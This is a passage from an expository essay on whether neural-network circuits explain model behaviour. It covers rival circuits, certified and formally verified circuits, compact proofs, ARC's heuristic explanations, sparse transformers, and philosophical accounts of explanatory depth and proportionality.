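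Kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right 95% of the time. This is better evidence for Mahale, but it concerns only the circuits' errors. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on more than 99% of such sentences, so most of those errors must come from ablating the rest of the model, and two ablations can damage the same mechanism in different ways.

Some of the evidence for a shared computation is also weaker than it looks. Makou and colleagues cite the 78–93% agreement as support, but their circuits for the four larger models were right on 88–96% of examples. At those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79–92% of examples. They also patched the residual stream between rare-word and common-word prompts and found that patching worked equally well in both directions. The patches worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M,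 where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they stored their answers in the same format.

The test with added connections avoids both problems and is the best reason to believe that the copying circuits share a mechanism. But it covers one search method with fixed settings, while Mahale's result concerns what happens when the settings change, so both can be right. To find out whether Mahale's circuits share a mechanism, a researcher could keep only those that retain most of the model's accuracy and check whether adding the connections unique to one circuit improves the others.

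### Whether there has to be a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept rival explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists don't need to choose between them. Likewise, a developer who only wants to change a behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit that makes the change possible.

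The comparison fails if the candidates give different predictions on untested inputs. In the OR network, {A} and {B} give the same predictions until something disables one of the nodes. Someone using a circuit to predict a model's behaviour in a new situation therefore needs to know whether other candidates give a different prediction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every candidate that the evidence does not rule out. For the OR network tested without interventions, researchers would correctly report that either node is enough, whereas saying "node A computes the output" would be misleading. In a large model, researchers can report only the candidates they have found, although a more abstract description may cover several of them.

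### Narrowing the field

Researchers can rule out some rival circuits with a more demanding score. In most of their searches, Chen and colleagues required only that a circuit give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With another search method, Edge Pruning, they compared this requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Under the stricter requirement, the overlap between the two least similar circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Chen and colleagues think the stricter score just adds connections that have nothing to do with choosing a name. That may be true of some of the added connections, but a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's other predictions is also a worse description of the model.

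Ablating everything the circuit leaves out also helps to distinguish rival circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the rejected connections raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect, and differences between rival circuits disappear.

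The completeness test, described earlier, selects {A, B} in the OR network. The independence test also rejects {A}, because B still produces the answer when A is removed. But the independence test doesn't always select a single circuit. Both of Chen and colleagues' circuits passed a version of it, since removing either one reduced the model's performance to chance.

#### Stability under changes to the examples

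Another approach is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on which examples the researcher happened to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee that works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, and search for a circuit using those that remain.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each component or connection appears.
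3. Include those that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, exclude those that are absent from more than τ, and make no decision about the rest.

The decisions about what to include and exclude hold, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by up to *r* added, deleted or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

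An edit can affect a search only if the edited example survives the random deletion. With *r* edits, the probability that at least one survives is at most 1 − pʳ, so a connection's share of the votes can fall by no more than that. A connection that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers five edits. With p = 0.5 it covers none, so each search has to use a small fraction of the data.

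On language tasks in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues found circuits that had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. In image models, the certified circuits also did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which suggests that the unstable parts were often tied to accidental features of the examples.

A stable answer can still be arbitrary. If a search method always tried to delete node B first, it would return {A} for the OR network every time, and the procedure would certify {A} as perfectly stable. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset. In Mahale's study, holding the sample of prompts fixed reduced disagreement between statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while holding the score fixed reduced it by 14. Even with the score fixed, 59% of pairs disagreed, so agreeing on one setting would not be enough to make the statements match.

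#### Chance findings among many candidates

Some competing components pass a test only by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because they tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. If a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% significance level and none mattered, about 1,600 would still pass.

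The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To find out how often a result arises by chance, researchers can apply the same method to networks with random weights:

p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 tests, a researcher would need about 650,000 random networks. Researchers can therefore save a lot of computation by choosing a few candidates on one set of examples and testing only those on another.

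Comparison with random networks can overturn a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Every layer's probe did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. The probes could predict sentiment, but there was no evidence that this was a result of training. Such comparisons rule out candidates that pass a test only because of chance or the architecture. They don't help decide between nodes A and B in the OR network, because both carry the answer.

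## Deducing the behaviour from the component

Even when the tests leave only one candidate circuit, a researcher may know which parts matter but not what they will do with a new prompt. Deducibility requires a description of those parts from which the researcher can work this out without running the model.

### The flagpole and the pills

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. This is called the *deductive-nomological model* ("nomological" means "involving laws"). On this model, we can explain why a flagpole's shadow is 10 metres long by deducing its length from the pole's height (10 metres), the sun's angle above the horizon (45 degrees) and the law that light travels in straight lines.

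This deduction also works backwards. The length of the shadow and the angle of the sun entail that the pole is 10 metres tall, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. The model also allows irrelevant premises, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon showed with another example. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Mr Jones regularly takes his wife's pills, so he does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant.

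Both problems arise in networks. In the AND network, an output of 1 entails that node A is 1 but doesn't explain why A is 1. The second problem arises if we add a node D that copies the input and connects to nothing else. The statement "Whenever A, B and D are all 1, the output is 1" is then true, and a researcher could use it to derive the output, even though D has no effect on the output.

### Strevens's repair

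Michael Strevens addressed both problems with the *kairetic account*, which he set out in his book *Depth* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the procedure:

1. Start with true premises that *causally entail* the event. They must entail it, and the derivation must follow the causal process that produced it.
2. Remove every premise that the derivation doesn't need, and weaken the others as far as possible while they still entail the event.

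Suppose a rock breaks a window. The first set of premises used to deduce this might include the rock's colour and exact speed. We can remove the colour, replace "11.3 metres per second" with "fast enough to break glass this thick", and still deduce that the window broke. The remaining premises describe only what made a difference to whether it broke.

The first step rules out explaining the pole's height by deriving it from the shadow, because the height causes the shadow's length. The second step removes the pills from the explanation of why Jones doesn't get pregnant, because his being a man is enough to explain it.

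An explanation's premises can be weakened too far. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than "a rock hit the window" and still entails that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires *cohesion*, meaning that the premises may cover only causal processes that are physically similar. Interpretability researchers need a limit like this too, because "the activations had one of the many sets of values that lead to 'Mary'" entails the answer without explaining it.

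A review of Strevens's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he trades generality, cohesion and accuracy against one another without saying how to measure them. The same difficulty arises for circuits, because a simpler description usually fits the model less well and researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Strevens's account combines necessity, sufficiency and deducibility. The premises it keeps are together sufficient for the behaviour, which can be deduced from them. Each premise is necessary only for that derivation. In the OR network on input 1, "A is 1" entails the output, and the derivation fails without it, so A explains the output even though ablating A changes nothing. The same is true of B. This is close to Mackie's non-redundant part of one sufficient condition. The matching experiment is the minimality test, which removes A when B is already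 off.

### Every output follows from the weights

Everything a model outputs can be deduced from its weights and the prompt by working through the layers in causal order, but this is the same as running the model. A derivation is useful only if it is much shorter than running the model on every input the claim covers. This is possible because a single fact about the weights can determine the model's behaviour on many inputs.

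In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much understanding a model shortens a proof of its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, no MLPs and a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

In the models, the head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to the attention. On the input 3, 50, 51, 7, the number 51 gets about 77% of the attention and 50 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is 51.

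This description also predicts which inputs are difficult. With three 50s and one 51, the 51 gets only 53% of the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so the models may fail when all four numbers are that small. But such inputs make up only about 0.01% of the total, and the average error rate is 0.08%, so most errors must have some other cause.

### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

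Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter one, the *cubic proof*, relies on the head averaging what it copies. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For example, to cover 12, 30, 45, 20, the proof checks inputs that keep the largest and last numbers but use only one of the other two, such as 12, 12, 45, 20 and 30, 30, 45, 20. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

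| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many dimensions a proof leaves unexplained. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up in the model to describe its behaviour fully, assuming the model has the structure the proof relies on. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding.

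The averaging trick uses a little understanding to tighten a guarantee. Suppose one quantity is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, and another is 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2. Their sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each separately guarantees only 0, because it uses y = 1 for the first quantity and y = 2 for the second. A researcher who knows that the second quantity depends mainly on y can move its average for each value of y into the first calculation and recover the 10.

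A proof of this kind is like an ablation in which an adversary chooses the replacement values, because the guarantee must hold even for the most damaging ones. This makes it a severe test of a description. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter for models whose attention more closely followed the simple rule, but even where this relationship was clearest, fit to the rule explained only 41% of the variation in tightness.

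Always answering 63 would be right on 6% of inputs. Even the weakest guarantee in the table is far above that, but it is also far below the models' accuracy.

### Errors without structure

The guarantees weaken because of small errors that nobody knows how to describe. Suppose a description leaves out 100 effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 from a logit. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 10. A proof can't assume this, so it has to allow for a total of 100.

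Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, but the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. Their model had only one attention head, and they expect such errors to accumulate across layers in larger models. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to add up, in which case no amount of interpretability work could remove the problem. They also say that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models.

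The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, but a tenth is the best estimate when no pattern in the digits is known. Anyone who finds a pattern can revise the estimate.

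Circuit researchers already reason heuristically. When they trace a connection from one curve-detecting neuron to another, they assume that no third neuron cancels it unless they find one. For the models that output the largest number, a heuristic explanation that estimated the errors came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate is not guaranteed, and it can be badly wrong if researchers have missed a pattern.

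### Counting surprise in bits

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by how surprising the behaviour remains once we have it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on. Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting one coin toss.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

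| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

*Nothing noticed.* Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each is as surprising as a coin toss.

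The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time when its inputs are random. The surprise per input falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits over 256 inputs. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit.

Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them starts at −1 and halves with each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Two inputs that tend to disagree are less likely to both be FALSE, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Noticing the 15 pairs takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits.

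Wherever the top half of the circuit has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half, because "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". One of the two is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. Noticing the seven pairs of gates takes seven more bits and removes all the remaining surprise.

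A researcher who ablated the final gate would find it necessary for the behaviour, but knowing only about that gate still leaves more than 100 bits of surprise. The explanation is good only once it covers how the two halves relate. An ablation study that ranked the gates by importance would not show this.

The number of bits depends on the possible alternatives. Counting one bit for the last gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and there is no obvious equivalent assumption for a weight in a trained network. ARC addresses this by comparing the total number of bits with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good enough explanation when a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts.

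### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC has since made its goal more concrete. Its *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) conjectures that for any network, given suitable advice about the network's structure, some mechanistic method can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is to deduce the estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes strings of *n* bits, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic method gives 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the observed outputs for the tested inputs and keeps the structural estimate of 0 for the rest. A derivation "without running the model to find out" can therefore include runs of the model,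 as long as it doesn't assume that untested inputs will behave like the tested ones.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods. The smallest one it discusses has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, *x* and *y*, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, whose behaviour is easy to derive. The notation max(*a*, 0) means *a* with negative values set to zero.

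1. After the first number, the neurons hold max(*x*, 0) and max(−*x*, 0). The first minus the second is always *x*.
2. After the second number, they hold max(*y* − *x*, 0) and max(*x* − *y*, 0).
3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or *y* − *x*. The logit for the second position is *x* − *y*.

The first position therefore has the larger logit exactly when *x* is smaller than *y*. For example, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0, and the logits are 2 and −2. These three steps cover infinitely many inputs without test cases. For the trained version, a similar analysis gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

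The networks quickly become harder to understand as they grow. ARC says it more or less fully understands a version with 32 weights, which reads three numbers, but not one with 432 weights, which reads ten. In the larger network, its researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to neurons in the handmade one, so the handmade network only partly explains how the trained one works.

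ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method for networks with random weights that calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, these networks are untrained, and the method works because their activations stay close to a bell-shaped distribution. Training can create patterns that the method doesn't track. In June, an ARC researcher wrote that they did not yet fully understand how to find and use such patterns in any non-trivial case.

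*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The essay points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

ARC expects some of its explanations to be as large and as hard to read as the network. If ARC succeeds, an algorithm could deduce the behaviour even though no person could follow the deduction. That would be enough to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, but it would not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation help people understand.

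### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A researcher who derives a behaviour from a circuit is relying on the circuit to act like the full model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this for small image models. For every input *z* within a fixed distance of the tested images, they require

|circuit's output on *z* − model's output on *z*| ≤ tolerance

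To check whether a circuit's output stays close enough to the model's, researchers join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then searches for an input on which the two outputs differ by too much, or proves that there isn't one.

They compared these verified circuits with ordinary circuits, which were found by testing only sample images. On four image datasets, all the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance for all nearby images, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of the ordinary ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one.

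They also verified that circuits keep working whatever realistic values replace the activations outside them. When they checked circuits found with zero or mean ablation in the same way, only 33% to 63% passed. Such verification partly solves the problem that sufficiency depends on the replacement value, because the verified claim covers a whole range of values.

Hadad and colleagues show, too, why removing unneeded parts is harder in a circuit than in an argument. Consider six nodes that compute the following from two inputs, *x* and *y*:

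- node 1 is *y*;
- nodes 2 and 3 are both *x*;
- nodes 4 and 5 are both *x* XOR *y*;
- node 6 is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals *y*. The circuit {1, 2, 3} also gives *y*, because nodes 2 and 3 cancel out. Removing any one of the three gives a wrong answer, so each seems necessary. But removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves node 1, which gives *y* on its own.

In a logical argument, adding a true premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so we can find the unneeded premises by trying to drop them one at a time. Adding a component to a circuit, however, can break it, as adding node 2 to {1} does. Strevens's second step therefore can't be applied to circuits without also checking groups of components. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time is enough if the guarantee covers both the inputs and the replacement values, and if any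 mixture of possible activations is also possible. Even then, the result may not be the smallest circuit. For example, {2, 4} also computes *y* and nothing can be dropped from it, but {1} is smaller.

The proofs for the verified circuits cover only small changes to particular images, and current verification programs can't handle large models. A proof that two networks give nearly the same output also doesn't explain how either works.

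### Checking the steps of an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose tests for the description itself. A researcher writes the interpretation as a program with as many steps as the model has parts, such as layers. The program works with readable features, so the researcher also has to supply rules for translating activations into features and back. Four conditions must then hold on all but a small share of inputs:

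- *Prefix equivalence*: run from the beginning, the program has the same features after each step as the translation finds in the model.
- *Component equivalence*: given the model's features before any one step, the program produces the right features after it.
- *Prefix replaceability*: replacing the first part of the model, up to any step, with the program leaves the model's output unchanged.
- *Component replaceability*: replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

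Checking each step separately can miss how errors build up across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known 2023 analysis of a transformer that does modular addition checked each step on its own and the output after replacing single steps, but not this buildup of errors.

The researchers applied the conditions to that model and to a new one. The new model is a transformer that determines whether five true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy all ten clauses in its input, such as "x₀ or not x₂". Its first block identifies the clauses, and its second checks possible settings. The researchers could not interpret the second block from its attention patterns, so they fitted decision trees to its behaviour.

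Such a tree can meet all four conditions without being easy to read, and Palumbo and colleagues leave readability to the researcher's judgement. Researchers also test the conditions on a sample of inputs. If a program passes on 300 random inputs, for example, the researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of inputs of that kind. The tests therefore show how far to trust a deduction about typical inputs, but the deduction might still be wrong for rare ones.

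### A circuit that people can read

Researchers can also train models to be easier to describe. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports on language models in which training forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few dozen others. One of these models completes Python code, where a string that opens with a single quote mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this has two MLP neurons and part of one attention head, and it uses five *channels*, which are single entries in the residual stream:

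1. One channel marks single quotes and another marks double quotes.
2. The two neurons, in the first layer, turn these into a channel for "this is a quote mark" and a channel for which type it is.
3. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first of these new channels to find the earlier quote mark, and copies its type to the last position.
4. The model outputs a quote mark of that type.

Someone who knows these steps can predict how the model will close a string they have never seen, because none of the steps depends on the words inside it. They can also use the steps to work out where to look for mistakes. For example, if a double-quoted string contains "it's", the head might copy the quote type from the apostrophe instead of the opening mark.

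OpenAI found that the circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and that the model fails without the circuit's connections. It is one of the few circuits in a language model that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and also let us deduce that behaviour. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. For harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, OpenAI could only partly explain the circuits.

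### Small models and specially trained ones

One objection is that nobody uses these sparse models, which are much smaller than leading models and inefficient to train. An ordinary model may close quotes by some other method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time in sparse models but not in ordinary ones, so the readability seems to come from the special training.

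OpenAI's researchers have tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. The bridges allow a mixture of layers from both models to predict text well. This makes the sparse model better evidence about the ordinary one, though the translation could still hide differences in how they reach an answer.

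Even small networks can be hard to explain. ARC's researchers could not fully explain the 432-weight network in AlgZoo despite substantial effort, though it was trained in the ordinary way. GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many weights. The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile turned to more immediate work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

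### What ordinary circuits leave underivable

In the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, some heads detect the repeated name and later ones copy the other name. This supports the modest deduction that GPT-2 small should prefer "Mary" in the original sentence, and the name that isn't repeated in sentences with other pairs of names.

Nobody can use this description to derive the size of the preference, measured as the mean logit difference, or to predict which sentences the model will get wrong. It leaves out how strongly each head responds to a particular name and what the parts outside the circuit add. Researchers can calculate all this from the weights, but only by running the model or doing about as much computation.

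On Strevens's account, a scientist can treat part of a system as a black box, assume that it does its job, and explain the rest. Similarly, a researcher explaining why the model outputs "Mary" and not "John" can assume that other components make it output a name. This is reasonable as long as the researcher lists the black boxes, because the deduction holds only while they work as assumed.

Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, but the circuit's results did not hold for sentences with an added adverb. Nothing in the circuit's description suggests that an adverb should matter, so someone deducing the model's behaviour from it would expect the results to hold. Researchers can look for gaps like this by writing down what their description implies for a new kind of sentence before they run the model on it.

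## How deep the explanation has to go

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be correct even if one is better. One explanation of why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" is that late heads copy that name to the output. A better one is that earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated and steer the late heads to the other name. Someone who knows this can work out more, such as what would happen if the earlier heads failed. Philosophers call this difference *explanatory depth*.

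### Plants and falling objects

For Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation combines a generalisation about how an outcome depends on some variables with the actual values of those variables. The generalisation can have exceptions, but it must stay true under at least some interventions that change the outcome. One of their examples is a formula for the height of a plant:

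height = a × water + b × fertiliser + error

A formula that predicts a plant's height from how much water it gets explains that height if extra water would make the plant taller by about the predicted amount, but the explanation is shallow. A theory of how plants grow would still hold in conditions where the formula fails. We could therefore use it to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which is what Hitchcock and Woodward mean by a deeper explanation.

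Their other main example is Galileo's law of free fall:

height = 4.9 × time²

By Galileo's law, an object falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds, so a 20-metre fall takes about 2 seconds. The law also holds for a fall of 10 or 40 metres, but it would fail if the earth had a different mass. Newton's laws replace the 4.9 with a quantity that depends on the earth's mass and radius. They imply that if the earth had twice the mass and the same radius, the 20-metre fall would take only 1.4 seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward think that stating a dependence the shallower explanation left in the background may be the most fundamental way to deepen it.

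Researchers can apply the same standards to a circuit. Suppose they multiply a head's output by *k* and find that

logit difference = 2.3 + 1.2*k*

The normal value, *k* = 1, gives 3.5, and zero ablation, *k* = 0, gives 2.3. The table adapts Hitchcock and Woodward's seven ways that one generalisation can improve on another.

| Improvement | Example | Test on the head |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate over the same range | A better measurement of local gravity | Check *k* = 0.5, where the formula predicts 2.9 |
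| Holds over a wider range | Relativity covers speeds at which Newton's laws fail | Try larger changes, such as *k* = 3 |
| Holds on both sides of the actual value | A rule that works for increases as well as decreases | Strengthen the head as well as weakening it |
| Has no gaps in its range | Galileo's law, compared with a version that is right only at a few heights | Try many values close to 1 |
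| Doesn't depend on how the value was set | Weekly water totals, compared with one total for the season | Produce the same change by patching from different prompts |
| Depends less on background conditions | Newton's laws, compared with Galileo's | Use new templates, or put unrelated text before the prompt |
| States what it depends on | Newton's laws include the earth's mass and radius | Find out why the formula failed and add the missing variable |

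A single ablation is a weak test of depth because it compares only two values of *k*. The formula 2.3 + 1.2*k*² fits both but predicts 2.6 instead of 2.9 at *k* = 0.5. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that an explanatory generalisation should hold for all values near the actual one. They compare a formula that is right only at scattered points to a broken watch that is right twice a day.

A generalisation can hold across changes in background conditions without being explanatory. Nearly any true statement about a plant, for example, would still hold if the price of tea changed. Failures are more informative because they show that the generalisation omits something the outcome depends on. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B failed on sentences with an added adverb. A deeper explanation would include whatever the adverb changes and predict which other additions cause the same failure.

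The depth of an explanation also doesn't depend on how many systems it covers. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit that snails and humans share and another that exists in only one species of snail. If the generalisations about both circuits hold under the same interventions, neither explanation is deeper. Likewise, finding induction heads in twenty models doesn't deepen the explanation of any one of them. Testing one model on new prompts does deepen its explanation, because the prompts change the conditions under which that model works.

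Accuracy and depth can conflict. A table of GPT-2 small's average score on each of the 15 templates would predict those averages better than a description of the circuit would. But the table would not help predict the score on a sixteenth template or the effect of an ablation.

### The peg and its particles

If an explanation is deeper when it lets us answer more what-if questions, lower-level explanations should always be deeper. A complete list of a model's weights is enough to work out what its activations and outputs would be under any intervention. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the lowest level best.

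In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave the example of a cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch, which fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The peg's shape and size explain this, since the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam thought that describing every particle in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

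Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's particles are causally relevant to whether it fits, unlike its green colour. Putnam may not care about the particles, but other people may have good reasons to. For example, finding out which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer helps to explain why smokers get it, even if different brands contain different ingredients. Putnam also argued that more general explanations are objectively better because science looks for laws, but Sober answers that there may be laws about the particles too.

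On this view, extra detail about a head's weights may be tedious, but it doesn't stop the description from explaining what the head does. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues by contrast that explanations in higher-level sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. Higher-level explanations are more convenient, since nobody can calculate share prices from particle physics, but Weslake thinks that even someone with a complete physics and unlimited ability to calculate would still have a reason to prefer an economic explanation. Weslake objects that Hitchcock and Woodward's account implies the opposite.

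### The pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality is the best-known attempt to say which level of explanation is right. Under this principle, a cause should include everything required for the effect and nothing more. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. The proportional cause is that the target was red. "The target was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. "The target was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one.

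Researchers can use the rule to choose between a neuron, a head and a whole layer. Suppose they patch corrupted activations into a clean run, one part of a layer at a time, and get these results:

| Part of the layer patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | 2.0 |
| One attention head | 1.9 |
| Everything except that head | 0.1 |
| The most influential neuron | 0.1 |

Here the head is the proportional choice. A description of the whole layer's state includes the head's state and much that wasn't needed for the effect, just as "scarlet" specifies more than "red". A description of the neuron's state leaves out nearly everything that matters. If the layer's neurons had together lowered the score by 1.9, and no head had much effect, the right choice would have been a group of neurons.

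The rule also applies to descriptions of the head's activation. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before writing to the residual stream, and their exact values are like the exact shade of the target. If the effect is that the model prefers "Mary", the proportional cause may be that the head's signal exceeded some threshold. The strength of the signal also matters if the effect is the size of that preference.

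Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't pick the right level. Woodward's earlier version of the rule requires a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. "Red rather than not red" matches "the pigeon pecks rather than doesn't peck". But so does "scarlet rather than cyan", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer red.

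One fix is to require the cause to cover every way the effect could come about. This favours red over scarlet, but it makes the cause too broad. A real pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. The best explanation would then be that it saw red *or* got food *or* was tickled, and so on. Similarly, ecologists who attribute a fall in rabbit numbers to an increase in foxes would have to add floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes to the cause.

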